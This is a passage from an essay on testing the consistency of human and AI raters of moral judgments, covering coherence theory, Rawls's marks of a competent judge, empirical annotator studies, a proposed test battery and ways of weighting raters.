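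Olsson proved a related theorem in 2005 about two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. A measure of coherence may give their agreement a higher score when the claim has one prior probability than when it has another. Olsson showed that there is always some probability of the witnesses being reliable at which the lower-scoring agreement is more likely to be true. So no informative measure of coherence always gives the higher score to the more probable set of claims, even when the sources are credible and independent.

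People still rely on coherence constantly, and usually with some success. Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that, on almost all the measures of coherence philosophers have proposed, more coherent sets of claims are usually also more probable. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that, in a simple standard case, higher coherence on some measures also indicates more reliable sources, though Schubert later proved that this holds for no measure in general. Olsson adds that incoherence is often a good reason to revise one's beliefs. That fits the figures for job applicants, where failing the test was much stronger evidence than passing it. The theorems concern how far claims support one another, so they don't affect the argument from contradictions.

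### Independence within one mind

In these proofs, two reports are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, hearing one report doesn't help us predict the other. Two answers from the same person rarely meet this condition, because she may remember her first answer or the same conviction may have produced both. Waiting a month between answers solves the memory problem, but the same conviction can still produce both. The tenth time the rater who gives animal suffering no weight judges the factory farm, her answer therefore provides no evidence beyond her first.

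Different ways of reaching a verdict could be partly independent if each could go wrong without the others. For example, a rater might react to Carl's case before thinking about any principle. She might accept a principle about harm because of cases unrelated to sharks, and later find that it implies the same verdict. She might also imagine the case from the fisherman's position and then from a swimmer's. If all of these lead to the same verdict, their agreement is better evidence than ten repetitions of one reaction, though her upbringing has presumably influenced all of them.

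Rawls included a condition of this kind in an early version of his method, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted to justify principles by showing that they are implicit in the verdicts of good judges. He therefore excluded any verdict that a judge had reached by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles, because such a verdict cannot fairly test the principles that produced it. This condition would exclude Victor's verdicts, which agree perfectly with his rule because he derived them from it. Rawls later dropped the condition, according to a Harvard seminar handout, *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), which adds that none of his filters rule out judgments because of their source.

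### Adjusting the facts to fit the verdict

A judge's beliefs about the facts may not independently support her moral judgments. For example, a rater who thinks capital punishment is wrong in itself and also believes that it fails to deter murder may not have two separate reasons to oppose it. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) asked people how moral various acts were, leaving aside the consequences, and what they thought the consequences would be. The more inherently immoral people considered an act, the less likely they thought it was to do any good. This was true of both artificial dilemmas and real issues, which a Cultural Cognition Project post says ranged from variants of the trolley problem to evidence about stem cell research.

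A correlation like this could have an innocent explanation, because people who believe that a policy has terrible effects may come to see it as wrong in itself. So Liu and Ditto also had people read essays on whether capital punishment is inherently moral or immoral. The essays gave no information about its effects but changed readers' beliefs about its costs and benefits. Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’* quotes the researchers as saying that "a clean separation of opinion and fact may be difficult to achieve".

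Adjusting one's beliefs in this way makes them more coherent. Someone who thinks that an act is wrong but would save many lives has a dilemma, which she can remove by persuading herself that it wouldn't save anyone. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, describe moral judgment as a process that often leads people to deny moral complexity and shape their factual beliefs to suit their intuitions. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What Is Right Is Right*, call one part of this process "factualization", which means constructing factual-looking justifications for moral evaluations. The rater's belief about deterrence is then not independent evidence for the rater's moral judgment.

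People may not consider it a fault to let moral considerations shape their factual beliefs. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated such considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence doesn't support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime. A judge who reasons this way can be sincere, consistent and badly informed. But many factual questions have known answers, so a tester can ask the judge what she believes about deterrence, for example, and compare her answer with the research. The tester can then ask what her verdict would be if the research had come out the other way. If it would be the same, her belief about deterrence was not one of her reasons.

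### Coherent by whose lights

Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula is possible but denies that he is making a mistake. As a Humean constructivist, she holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values, and that valuing things does not in itself commit anyone to particular moral conclusions. On her view, Caligula therefore has conclusive reason to torture people for fun. He has made no error by his own standards, though we may still hate what he does and try to stop him.

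Korsgaard, who defends a Kantian version of constructivism, argues instead that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to the moral law, so a Caligula who thought everything through would find a contradiction in his outlook. If she is right, consistency tests of wording, ranking or repetition miss the contradiction only because they are too shallow. But to use her argument, a tester would first have to show that the contradiction exists, and philosophers have disputed that for decades.

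If Street is right, consistency tests measure something close to moral competence, because people go wrong mainly by misunderstanding what their own values imply. Her theory is the most favorable one for such tests, but it is little help to anyone choosing an adviser. A coherent Caligula could tell a hospital what follows from his own values, but the hospital needs an adviser whose values are close to its own or its patients', and a test of internal consistency can't identify one. Maclure, who defends a version of Humean constructivism, adds a role for the shared history in which people's moral values develop, and a standard that depends on shared values requires comparing people with one another.

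Many philosophers reject Street's conclusion because they think torturing people for fun is wrong whatever the torturer values. Street replies that if moral truth didn't depend on anyone's values, only one of countless coherent systems of values would match it. The chance that ours is the right one would be tiny, and we would probably be as hopeless at recognizing moral truth as Caligula, or as somebody who cares above all about counting blades of grass.

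In *Moral Lottery* (2011), Chappell replies that we give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works, but nothing requires us to give every coherent system of values equal odds. We can think it far more probable that suffering is bad than that it is good. This seems right, although Caligula could defend his own starting point the same way. As with the two witnesses, some moral beliefs must already be credible before coherence can make them more so. A tester who includes undisputed cases, such as torturing a child for fun, is relying on the credibility of the verdicts about them.

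### Marks of a competent judge

Rawls tried in 1951 to identify competent moral judges without first deciding which moral views are correct. He insisted that nobody should count as competent because of what he says about particular cases or which principles he uses, since it would then be circular to justify principles by pointing out that competent judges follow them. He also objected to ideologies that reserve competence for one race, class or institution, because belonging to such a group has no known connection with coming to know anything. A competent judge, he thought, has these characteristics:

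- normal intelligence, which need not be high
- knowledge of the world, and of the facts of the case
- reasonableness, which includes looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and allowing for one's own biases
- sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, through experience or imagination

Rawls counted even a competent judge's verdicts only if they were "considered". The judge must be informed and disinterested, have heard everyone concerned, and feel certain. The verdict must also be stable, meaning that competent judges in general reach the same verdict on similar cases at different times, which is more than a repeat test requires. Consistency was therefore one requirement among many, and most of the others concern how the judge reached the verdict.

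Knowing the facts is the easiest requirement to test. A test would expose many of the people who adjust the facts to fit their verdicts, but not Caligula, who may know a great deal about what hurts people, or Victor, who has studied the law.

Rawls's reasonable judge will also reconsider in light of new evidence and arguments, which a tester can check by changing one fact in a case. Victor's verdict on a lawful eviction stays the same when the tester adds that it would leave a sick tenant to freeze. A judge whose verdicts never respond to suffering, consent or a broken promise is probably missing something, even if people disagree about how much each of these matters. Changing a fact is a better test than rewording the case, because Victor can't pass it by habit. It would also count against the dogmatism that Biggs and Colesante found among some high scorers on Lind's test. But a tester has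 to decide which facts are relevant and which way they should move the verdict, because Caligula responds to every increase in suffering too, in the wrong direction.

Sympathetic knowledge does exclude Caligula. Rawls's judge must imagine all the interests in conflict and give each the same care as if it were his own. Because this is close to a moral principle of impartiality, Caligula could object that Rawls excludes him before considering any of his judgments. Alican (2017) argues more broadly in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics* that Rawls's design promises objectivity but produces a more doctrinaire outcome than the method should allow. Still, people who disagree about the doctrine of double effect can usually agree on this much impartiality. A more practical limitation is that Rawls mentions only human interests, so the rater who gives animal suffering no weight would pass.

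A tester can check part of this requirement without making a moral judgment. The rater describes what is at stake for the tenant and for the landlord, and people who have been tenants and landlords say whether she has understood their position. This test wouldn't show whether she cares about them, so Caligula might do well. Victor would probably do badly, because his rule has never required him to find out what is at stake for other people.

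Agreement with other judges is the most useful addition to a test of consistency, provided that the judges are credible and independent. If two raters are each right 70 percent of the time, their errors are unrelated, and each case has two possible verdicts, they will agree on the right verdict in 49 percent of cases and on the wrong one in 9 percent. They are therefore right in about 84 percent of the cases where they agree. If they always make the same errors, that figure is only 70 percent. A panel of Virginian slaveholders in 1850 would have agreed about slavery, but they had the same upbringing and the same source of income. The tester should therefore choose judges with different backgrounds and interests, and include people who would be harmed by a bad verdict.

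This would still count against a reformer whose contemporaries are mistaken. An abolitionist on a panel of Virginians would have looked incompetent. It also gives no guidance where competent judges disagree. Rawls thought it unreasonable to be confident in a verdict that competent people dispute, and he preferred cases that were familiar and not especially difficult. He hoped to find principles that matched competent judges' verdicts on such cases and could then justify decisions on others. A company that selects raters by their agreement on easy cases similarly assumes that they will judge harder ones well. That assumption could be wrong about Victor, whose rule gives the right answer to most ordinary questions.

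## Screening human raters by consistency

A company that hires raters sees their verdicts but rarely the rules behind them, so it can't easily tell Victor from a thoughtful rater. Testers in several fields already reject people who contradict themselves, mostly to screen out those who aren't paying attention. Their results give some idea of how strict a consistency screen can be before it rejects the wrong people.

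### Screens already in use

In the Defining Issues Test, people both rate and rank the issues, so their ratings can contradict their rankings. Someone who ranks an issue first shouldn't rate any other issue higher. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) describes using these contradictions to find people who filled in the form at random, including some who marked the answer sheet in the shape of a Christmas tree.

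The test's original checks were based on each person's top two issues. People failed if they had more than eight contradictions on one dilemma, or contradictions on more than two dilemmas. Other checks excluded people who skipped questions, gave nearly every issue the same rating, or favored meaningless items written to sound impressive. Together, the checks excluded 46 of 200 people, including 58 percent of the ninth graders but only 8 percent of the graduate and professional students.

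Rest and colleagues suspected that they were rejecting too many people, since serious participants sometimes change their minds as they read about more issues. Their new check gives each contradiction 1 to 4 points, with the most for contradictions about the top-ranked issue. It adds up the points over five dilemmas and rejects anyone with more than 200 out of a possible 600. They chose this cutoff by trial and error so that it rejected forms they had filled with nonsense but accepted most real ones. The new set of checks removed only 8 of the 200 people.

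Scores on the new test, which had looser checks, correlated .69 with level of education, compared with .62 for the old test with its strict checks. A new scoring formula explains part of the improvement. Rest and colleagues suggest that the strict checks had weakened the correlation by removing so many of the youngest participants, who had the lowest scores. The ninth graders may have contradicted themselves because they found the questions hard to read or got bored, and removing people for such reasons changes the makeup of the sample.

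Wine competitions have no answer key either. According to Phoenix New Times, Robert Hodgson noticed that his own wines did inconsistently in contests, so he persuaded the organizers of the California State Fair competition to serve judges some wines three times from the same bottle. A judge's scores for the same wine typically varied by four points either way, and only 10 percent of judges stayed within two points.

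Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, suggested calling a judge an expert only if the judge's weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, is at least 0.7. Fewer than 30 percent of the judges in either of two studies would have qualified. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013), Hodgson and Cao developed the idea into a test that judges pass by giving similar awards to identical wines. They calculated the probability of passing by luck for each definition of "similar". Few judges at a major competition passed, and many who failed had long careers in the wine industry. Experience seems to be a weak guarantee of consistency in wine judges, much as a doctorate in ethics is weak protection against order effects.

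*Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) found more favorable results when it correlated the ratings that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines. Only about 10 percent of the judges were indistinguishable from people rating at random. Both results can be right, because a judge can do far better than chance and still fall short of a kappa of 0.7. The share of judges who count as competent therefore depends heavily on the cutoff, and in ethics nobody can set the cutoff by testing a group already known to be competent.

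People who label text for language software rarely face such tests. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often labellers agreed with themselves. They then had 16 American crowd workers label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks included deciding whether a post is offensive and whether one sentence follows from another. The workers repeated their own label 74.2 percent of the time and agreed with one another 66.7 percent of the time.

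Individual workers agreed with themselves only 67.5 to 81.5 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 texts each, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, so roughly half of the variance between workers was probably luck. A company that ranked them by these scores would have ranked them partly at random, and one that required 85 percent would have rejected everyone. The researchers chose the texts because earlier labellers had disagreed on them, which presumably lowered the scores, but raters who judge contested moral questions face similar material.

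In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) studied a rating task closer to moral judgment. Forty raters judged a chatbot's last reply in each of 990 conversations with people. They first said whether the conversation made sense, then answered "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure" to 24 questions about different kinds of harm. Four months later the researchers repeated the exercise with 96 raters, 19 of whom had taken part in the first round. Eleven of the 19 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

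These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers each person gave twice. Someone who rated all 990 conversations in both rounds would have given 24,750 pairs of answers, so ten contradictions could be an excellent result. But 3,199 contradictions would be 13 percent even of that maximum, and the true rate was probably much higher, because the average rater saw only about 410 conversations per round.

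### Consistency instead of agreement with the majority

Managers often look for poor raters by measuring how far each one strays from the majority. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, object that this removes people with unusual views as well as careless people. They imagine asking people from two warring countries who is winning. If most of the raters come from one side, the method will classify everyone from the other side as unreliable. The majority can also depend on chance. On about a quarter of the conversations that Aroyo and colleagues used, the 40 raters split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe", so a panel of three or five could have had a majority for either.

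Dutta and colleagues instead compare each rater with herself. They show a language model ten social media comments that she labeled "offensive" or "non-offensive" and ask it to predict how she labeled others. If the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, is below 0.45, they treat her as inconsistent and drop her. This kept about 70 percent of raters in one collection of labels and about 55 percent in another.

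They then tested how well a model could predict the combined opinions of the remaining Democrats, Republicans and independents. In the first collection, the F1 scores were between .67 and .70, compared with .64 to .67 after screening by CrowdTruth, an established method based on agreement between raters. In the second collection, the scores were .56 to .62, compared with .44 to .45 after CrowdTruth screening.

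The design of this comparison favors the new method. Dropping the people whose labels a language model predicts poorly should make the remaining labels easier for the same model to predict, even if the people dropped were the more thoughtful ones. The scores for individuals are also rough. In the larger collection, each person rated about 20 comments and ten of those went into the prompt, so each score depended on predictions for only about ten comments.

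Being predictable is also different from being consistent. A rater who weighs the speaker's tone, the target and the context may be perfectly consistent in a way that ten examples don't reveal. A rater who calls every comment offensive would be easy to predict. One rater whom Dutta and colleagues describe as inconsistent labelled a comment against government control of abortion as offensive and a ruder comment with the same message as non-offensive. But the first comment also called the protests "ridiculous", and the rater may have objected to that.

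Raters who compare AI answers pose the same difficulty, because two careful people can prefer different ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways of checking these raters. An expert can label some of the same pairs, or the company can slip some pairs into the rater's work twice. In their model, a rater pays full attention to a share η of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. Even when she pays attention, there is a probability δ that she has no settled preference and answers at random the second time. The chance that her two answers agree is then

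agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

A rater who answers at random agrees with herself half the time. One who attends to 80 percent of pairs, answers those consistently, and guesses on the rest agrees with herself 90 percent of the time. For a rater who attends to 95 percent, the figure is 97.5 percent. If raters fail when they contradict themselves on more than five of 100 repeated pairs, about 4 percent of the more attentive raters would fail and about 6 percent of the less attentive ones would pass.

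Comparing a rater's labels with an expert's is much less informative when people's tastes differ. Suppose that on every pair, 70 percent of people prefer one answer to the other, and the rater and the expert each have a 70 percent chance of choosing it. An attentive rater would agree with the expert 58 percent of the time, and a coin-tosser 50 percent. Liu and colleagues estimate that, on three of the four sets of real preferences they examined, even an ideal expert would have to check 100 to 500 pairs to assess one rater. If raters produce 1,000 labels a week, having the experts do the rating might make as much sense.

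This advantage depends on δ being small, and Liu and colleagues assumed values for it instead of measuring it in people. Repeated pairs measure only the product η(1 − δ), so a rater who is inattentive on 20 percent of pairs looks the same as an attentive one who is undecided on 20 percent. In the example with 100 repeats, about three-quarters of the more attentive raters would fail if δ were just 0.1. On Abercrombie and colleagues' offensive language task, raters repeated their label 74.4 percent of the time, which implies a product of about 0.49. They may have guessed on about half of the posts, or read every post carefully and had no firm opinion on about half.

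The formula also assumes that careless raters answer at random. A rater who always picks the answer on the left agrees with herself every time and looks perfectly attentive. Swapping the two answers when a pair is repeated would catch her, because she would contradict herself on every pair, but it would not catch a rater who always picks the longer answer.

Some developers use AI models instead of people as judges, and these models also contradict themselves. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six AI judges 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They asked the judges about each rule separately and about the whole set at once. A conversation that breaks any one rule breaks the set, so the answers should match. The answers conflicted on roughly 10 to 30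 percent of conversations when the set had two rules, and on 40 to 80 percent when it had all 57.

A chatbot told a parent to try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules together. Liao and colleagues also describe a judge that flagged a chatbot for encouraging a "buzzed" user to take over the driving from a drunker friend, but only when it checked the rule about illegal behavior alone.

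Part of the increase with the number of rules arises because more checks give more chances for error. A judge that wrongly reports a violation in 1 percent of its single-rule checks will report at least one in 44 percent of conversations after 57 checks, if the mistakes are independent. But Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts rule by rule, and in nearly all the significant shifts, judges were more lenient when they saw a rule among the others. When a judge gave its verdicts on each rule and on the whole set in a single reply, the verdicts were almost always consistent. The contradictions appeared between separate requests, so a tester who asks related questions together is likely to miss them, with AI judges and perhaps with people.

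### A battery of five tests

Each kind of consistency test has a different weakness, so a company would do better to combine several. The table describes a possible set of tests for a rater who answers "permissible" or "wrong", and gives the results of two people the company should reject.

| Part | What the rater does | Someone who tosses a coin | Someone who calls every act wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
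| Repeated cases | Judges 20 cases again with only the names changed | Same verdict on 50% | Same verdict on 100% |
| Reframed pairs | Judges 20 cases again under equivalent descriptions | Same verdict on 50% | Same verdict on 100% |
| Ranking | Compares seven options two at a time | About 9 circular triads out of a possible 14 | Does not apply |
| Principles | States principles, then judges 20 new cases they cover | Follows them on 50% | Follows them on 100%, if the principle is that everything is wrong |
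| Contrast pairs | Judges 20 cases again after one relevant fact has changed | Verdict changes as it should on 25% | Verdict changes on 0% |

The contrast pairs test whether a rater can tell morally different cases apart, which the other parts mostly don't measure. In one pair, a woman promises to attend her friend's wedding but stays at home to watch television. In the changed version, she stays away because her son is in hospital. Nearly everyone would call the first wrong and the second permissible. A rater who tossed a coin for each answer would give that pair of answers a quarter of the time. Victor calls both permissible, because neither is illegal.

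A rater who judges only by the law could pass on pairs in which the law changes along with the moral facts, so the tester should include many pairs in which the moral facts change but the law doesn't. The tester should also vary the relevant fact, using consent in some pairs and a promise, an injury or an emergency in others. Half of the changes should make the act worse, so that a rater can't pass by always being more lenient the second time.

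The contrast pairs make the battery partly an external test, but this is unavoidable if the company wants to reject dogmatic raters. The tester can limit the influence of her own opinions by using only changes that people with opposing moral views accept as relevant. She could also have a varied panel judge the pairs beforehand, then drop any pair on which the panel disagrees.

All the tests fit into two sessions two weeks apart. In the first, the rater states her principles, judges 60 cases and makes the 21 pairwise comparisons needed to rank seven options. In the second, she judges the 60 cases again, with 20 unchanged, 20 reframed and 20 with a changed fact, mixed with 20 new cases that test her principles. That makes 161 judgments, which take under two hours in total at 40 seconds each. The interval between sessions should be the same for every rater, because Abercrombie and colleagues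 cite two studies in which labellers contradicted themselves more the longer they waited.

A simple score combines the parts that use pairs. Let *K* be the share of repeated and reframed cases on which the rater keeps her verdict, and *M* the share of contrast pairs on which her verdict moves as it should. Then

score = K + M − 1.

A careful rater who keeps 90 percent of her verdicts when they should stay the same, and changes 80 percent correctly when they should change, scores 0.7. A coin-tosser scores −0.25, and someone who judges every act wrong scores 0. A rater who gives the opposite of a good judge's verdict every time also scores 0, because his verdicts always change in the wrong direction, though counting contradictions alone could not distinguish him from the good judge. If Victor gets 30 percent of the contrast pairs right because the law happens to agree with the correct verdicts,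 he scores 0.3.

Averaging all five parts would be a mistake because a high average can hide a very low score on one part. Victor might get 100 percent on everything except the contrast pairs and 30 percent on those, for an average of 86, while a careful rater with 90, 85, 95, 85 and 80 averages 87. Requiring a minimum score on each part is better, but each part will wrongly fail some competent raters. If every part independently fails 4 percent of them, about 82 percent will pass all five, and if every part fails 10 percent, only about 59 percent will. The minimums therefore have to be fairly lenient, and raters who say they don't judge by principles should skip the part on principles.

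### How many cases make a usable score

The number of cases needed depends on which raters the company wants to tell apart. Twenty repeated cases are enough to detect coin-tossers. If the company allows up to five contradictions, only about 2 percent of coin-tossers will pass, and about 1 percent of raters who contradict themselves 10 percent of the time will fail. Twenty contrast pairs are also enough. If the company requires at least 12 correct changes, 99 percent of raters who get 80 percent of pairs right will pass, but fewer than one in a thousand coin-tossers will.

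Separating two groups of attentive raters takes many more cases. In the next table, a steady rater contradicts herself on 10 percent of cases in the long run and an erratic one on 20 percent.

| Repeated or reframed cases | Contradictions allowed | Steady raters who fail | Erratic raters who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 26% | 38% |
| 25 | 3 | 24% | 23% |
| 50 | 7 | 12% | 19% |
| 100 | 14 | 7% | 8% |

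The battery has 40 such cases, so it can reliably reject people who guess but will often misclassify people who waver. A company that needs a finer distinction could keep adding repeated cases to a rater's ordinary work after hiring her. Ten a week would give 100 in ten weeks, and she would be judging the kind of material the company uses.

The company should also test the battery on people already doing the job before setting a cutoff. If their median contradiction rate is 25 percent, roughly what it was for Abercrombie and colleagues' crowd workers, a limit of 14 percent would reject most of them, and the fault may lie with the questions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. It identifies five sources of bad labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility,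 subjectivity, and the labellers' identity. Rejecting raters mainly addresses error. If most raters contradict themselves on the same case, the company should suspect that the case is ambiguous or lacks a fact the raters needed.

### Who gets through

Suppose 1,000 people apply to be raters. Of these, 300 are competent, 500 are careless and 200 are dogmatic, meaning they apply one crude rule to everything. The company tests only whether each applicant's answers are consistent with each other. Competent people pass only 80 percent of the time because some waver or reconsider. Careless people pass 20 percent of the time and dogmatic people 90 percent.

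The 520 people who pass the test include 240 who are competent, 100 who are careless and 180 who are dogmatic. Screening raises the competent share from 30 to 46 percent and cuts the careless share from 50 to 19 percent. It also raises the dogmatic share from 20 to 35 percent, because dogmatic people pass at a higher rate than either of the other groups.

The effect on the company's data depends on the cases. Suppose competent raters are right 90 percent of the time, careless raters are right 50 percent of the time, and dogmatic raters all use Victor's rule. The rule is always right on ordinary cases and always wrong on certain others, such as the broken promise about the wedding. The table compares four ways of choosing raters. The stricter screen passes 50 percent of competent people, 2 percent of careless people and 85 percent of dogmatic people. The last row shows the original screen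 with contrast pairs added, assuming that 90 percent of the competent people who reach the pairs pass them, as do 20 percent of the others who reach them.

| | Competent | Careless | Dogmatic | Right verdicts on ordinary cases | Right verdicts where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 300 | 500 | 200 | 72% | 52% |
| Consistency screen | 240 | 100 | 180 | 86% | 51% |
| Stricter consistency screen | 150 | 10 | 170 | 94% | 42% |
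| Consistency screen and contrast pairs | 216 | 20 | 36 | 88% | 75% |

The consistency screen greatly improves verdicts on ordinary cases, which the company could have checked anyway, but has no effect on verdicts where the rule fails. A stricter screen improves the ordinary verdicts further but makes verdicts worse where the rule fails. In those cases, a large panel's majority vote would usually have been right before the stricter screen and would usually be wrong after it. Careless raters make random errors, which tend to cancel out as the company collects more verdicts, but the dogmatic raters all err in the same direction.

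If the dogmatic raters followed different rules, their errors would partly cancel too, and the damage would be smaller. These pass rates are invented, and nobody knows how many applicants for such jobs resemble Victor. But whatever the exact numbers, if dogmatic people pass a test more often than competent people do, the test raises the ratio of dogmatic to competent raters, however many careless people it removes.

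Contrast pairs improve the result only because dogmatic people fail them. If Victor's rule fit the pairs the company had written, the last row would look like the second. The pairs also reject another 24 competent applicants, so the complete screen rejects 84 of the original 300.

### Coaching

Applicants will try to learn what the company wants, particularly if the work pays well. Liu and colleagues design pay schemes in which a rater's earnings depend on how often she agrees with herself. In their model, as the number of checks grows, pay that rises in proportion to agreement approaches the best possible result faster than a single bonus for reaching a target. The model assumes that a rater can agree with herself more often only by being more attentive. A real rater can also keep notes or adopt a simple rule, such as always preferring the more polite answer, and would then earn more for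 worse work.

A company can make raters' notes less useful by changing names and details between sessions and drawing cases from a large pool. It can't stop raters from adopting rules, because following a rule is a good way to pass a consistency test, so the contrast pairs matter more once money is involved. Someone who has learned to judge every act by whether anybody was hurt will get the pairs about promises and consent wrong.

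Coaching could defeat the contrast pairs as well. If the tester always signals a relevant change with phrases like "she had agreed to this", applicants can learn to react to the phrase. To prevent this, the tester can include pairs in which the added detail sounds important but makes no difference, much as the Defining Issues Test includes lofty-sounding but meaningless items. But an applicant who prepares by learning to look for consent, promises and injuries in every case has learned something useful for the job.

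### People who reconsider

The consistency screen rejects 60 competent people, a fifth of the competent applicants. Some are unlucky, but others resemble Alice, who changed 20 of her 100 verdicts for a good reason and would fail any test with a limit of 14 contradictions. The rejections are therefore not random. The screen will probably keep the competent people who think quickly and seldom revisit a decision, and lose some of those who keep thinking after the first session.

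The company could give a third session to any applicant who fails on repeated cases but does well on the contrast pairs. If she sticks to most of her new verdicts, she has probably changed her mind, and the company can score her on the last two sessions. This would take some applicants another hour and let through a few raters who had only wavered. That seems worthwhile, since wavering raters add noise to the data, but losing people who listen to arguments gives dogmatic raters more influence.

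Screening for consistency may also favor people who care about only one thing. In the experiments on kidney patients, participants wavered most when the facts they cared about favored each patient almost equally. Someone who looks only at the years of life a patient would gain will rarely face a close call and so will seldom contradict herself, while someone who gives similar weight to age, need and responsibility for dependents will face many. The tester can reduce this bias by including fewer close calls among the repeated cases, although these are often the cases on which the company most wants an opinion.

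### Losing some kinds of rater

Unlike a screen based on agreement with the majority, a consistency screen keeps people with unusual opinions if their opinions are steady. It also has an advantage where groups differ in how much their members agree. In Aroyo and colleagues' study, American raters agreed with one another more than Indian raters did, so a screen based on agreement would tend to favor Americans.

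But consistency screens also exclude some groups more than others. The strict checks on the Defining Issues Test removed ninth graders seven times as often as graduate students. Dutta and colleagues' method generally kept more Democrats than Republicans or independents, and they warn that biases in the language models they use could affect the results. Two wordings that mean the same thing to one group may also differ in meaning for another, especially for people judging in a second language, and their changed verdicts would then reflect a flaw in the test.

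The company should compare pass rates between groups before it uses the screen to reject anyone. If one group fails much more often, the company can check which cases its members contradicted themselves on. Contradictions spread evenly across the cases suggest inattention, while contradictions concentrated in a few reframed pairs suggest that the descriptions in those pairs were never equivalent for that group. Even after fixing those pairs, the company may want to lower the cutoff for people whose perspective it would otherwise lack. An extra 5 points of noise from a few raters may matter less than having nobody on the panel who has rented a home or lived under the law in question.

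### Weighting raters and returning contradictions

Rejecting raters wastes information, because a rater just below the cutoff is almost as useful as one just above it. The alternative is to keep most raters and give the better ones more weight. If each rater has a known probability *e* of error on a question with two answers, and the errors are independent, the best weight for a rater's vote is the natural logarithm of (1 − *e*)/*e*.

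The company doesn't know *e*, but it could estimate each rater's error rate from how often she contradicts herself, assuming that her errors are independent and that she is usually right. A rater who contradicts herself on 20 percent of repeated cases would have an estimated error rate of 11 percent and a weight of 2.1. At 10 percent, her estimated error rate would be 5 percent and her weight 2.9. A rater who tossed a coin would have a weight of 0. Victor never contradicts himself, so his estimated error rate is 0, his weight is infinite, and he would decide every case alone. Any scheme that weights people by consistency alone has to cap the weights, and even then Victor gets the maximum.

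Weighting by *K* + *M* − 1 avoids this. Suppose the company screens no one out and gives each of the 300 competent applicants a weight of 0.7, each of the 200 dogmatic ones 0.3 and the careless ones zero. The weighted share of right verdicts is then 92 percent on ordinary cases and 70 percent where Victor's rule fails. This is close to the results of the screen with contrast pairs, and no competent applicant is turned away, but the company would have to pay 500 careless people for verdicts it ignores. It could instead reject only applicants with scores near or below zero and weight the rest. Scores based on 40 or 60 pairs are imprecise, so the weights should differ less than the scores do.

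The company can also show raters their contradictions and ask them to sort them out. In *Fallible but improvable*, inconsistency fell more when people saw the two cases in a pair together than when they judged them again separately. A rater who has called Carl's noise permissible in one session and wrong in the other would see both versions and say whether one verdict was a slip, she has changed her mind, the cases differ in a way that matters, or she thinks both options are acceptable.

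If the rater made a slip, her explanation lets the company know which label to correct. If she changed her mind, the company should prefer the later label. If she thinks the two descriptions differ, the tester may find that the pair was never equivalent. If she thinks both options are acceptable, the question should have allowed that answer. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish inconsistency from justified disagreement, and asking the rater to explain is a fairly easy way to start. As with Alice, the tester can check the explanation against new cases.

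A rater who is shown a contradiction between her verdicts may resolve it by changing the one that was right. Liao and colleagues met the same problem when they trained an AI judge to be more consistent. They trained its verdicts on the whole set of rules to match its verdicts on single rules, but they point out that the reverse would have been equally valid and that developers should make this choice openly. The company should also train and test raters on different cases, because a rater who has resolved a contradiction about Carl will remember what she decided.
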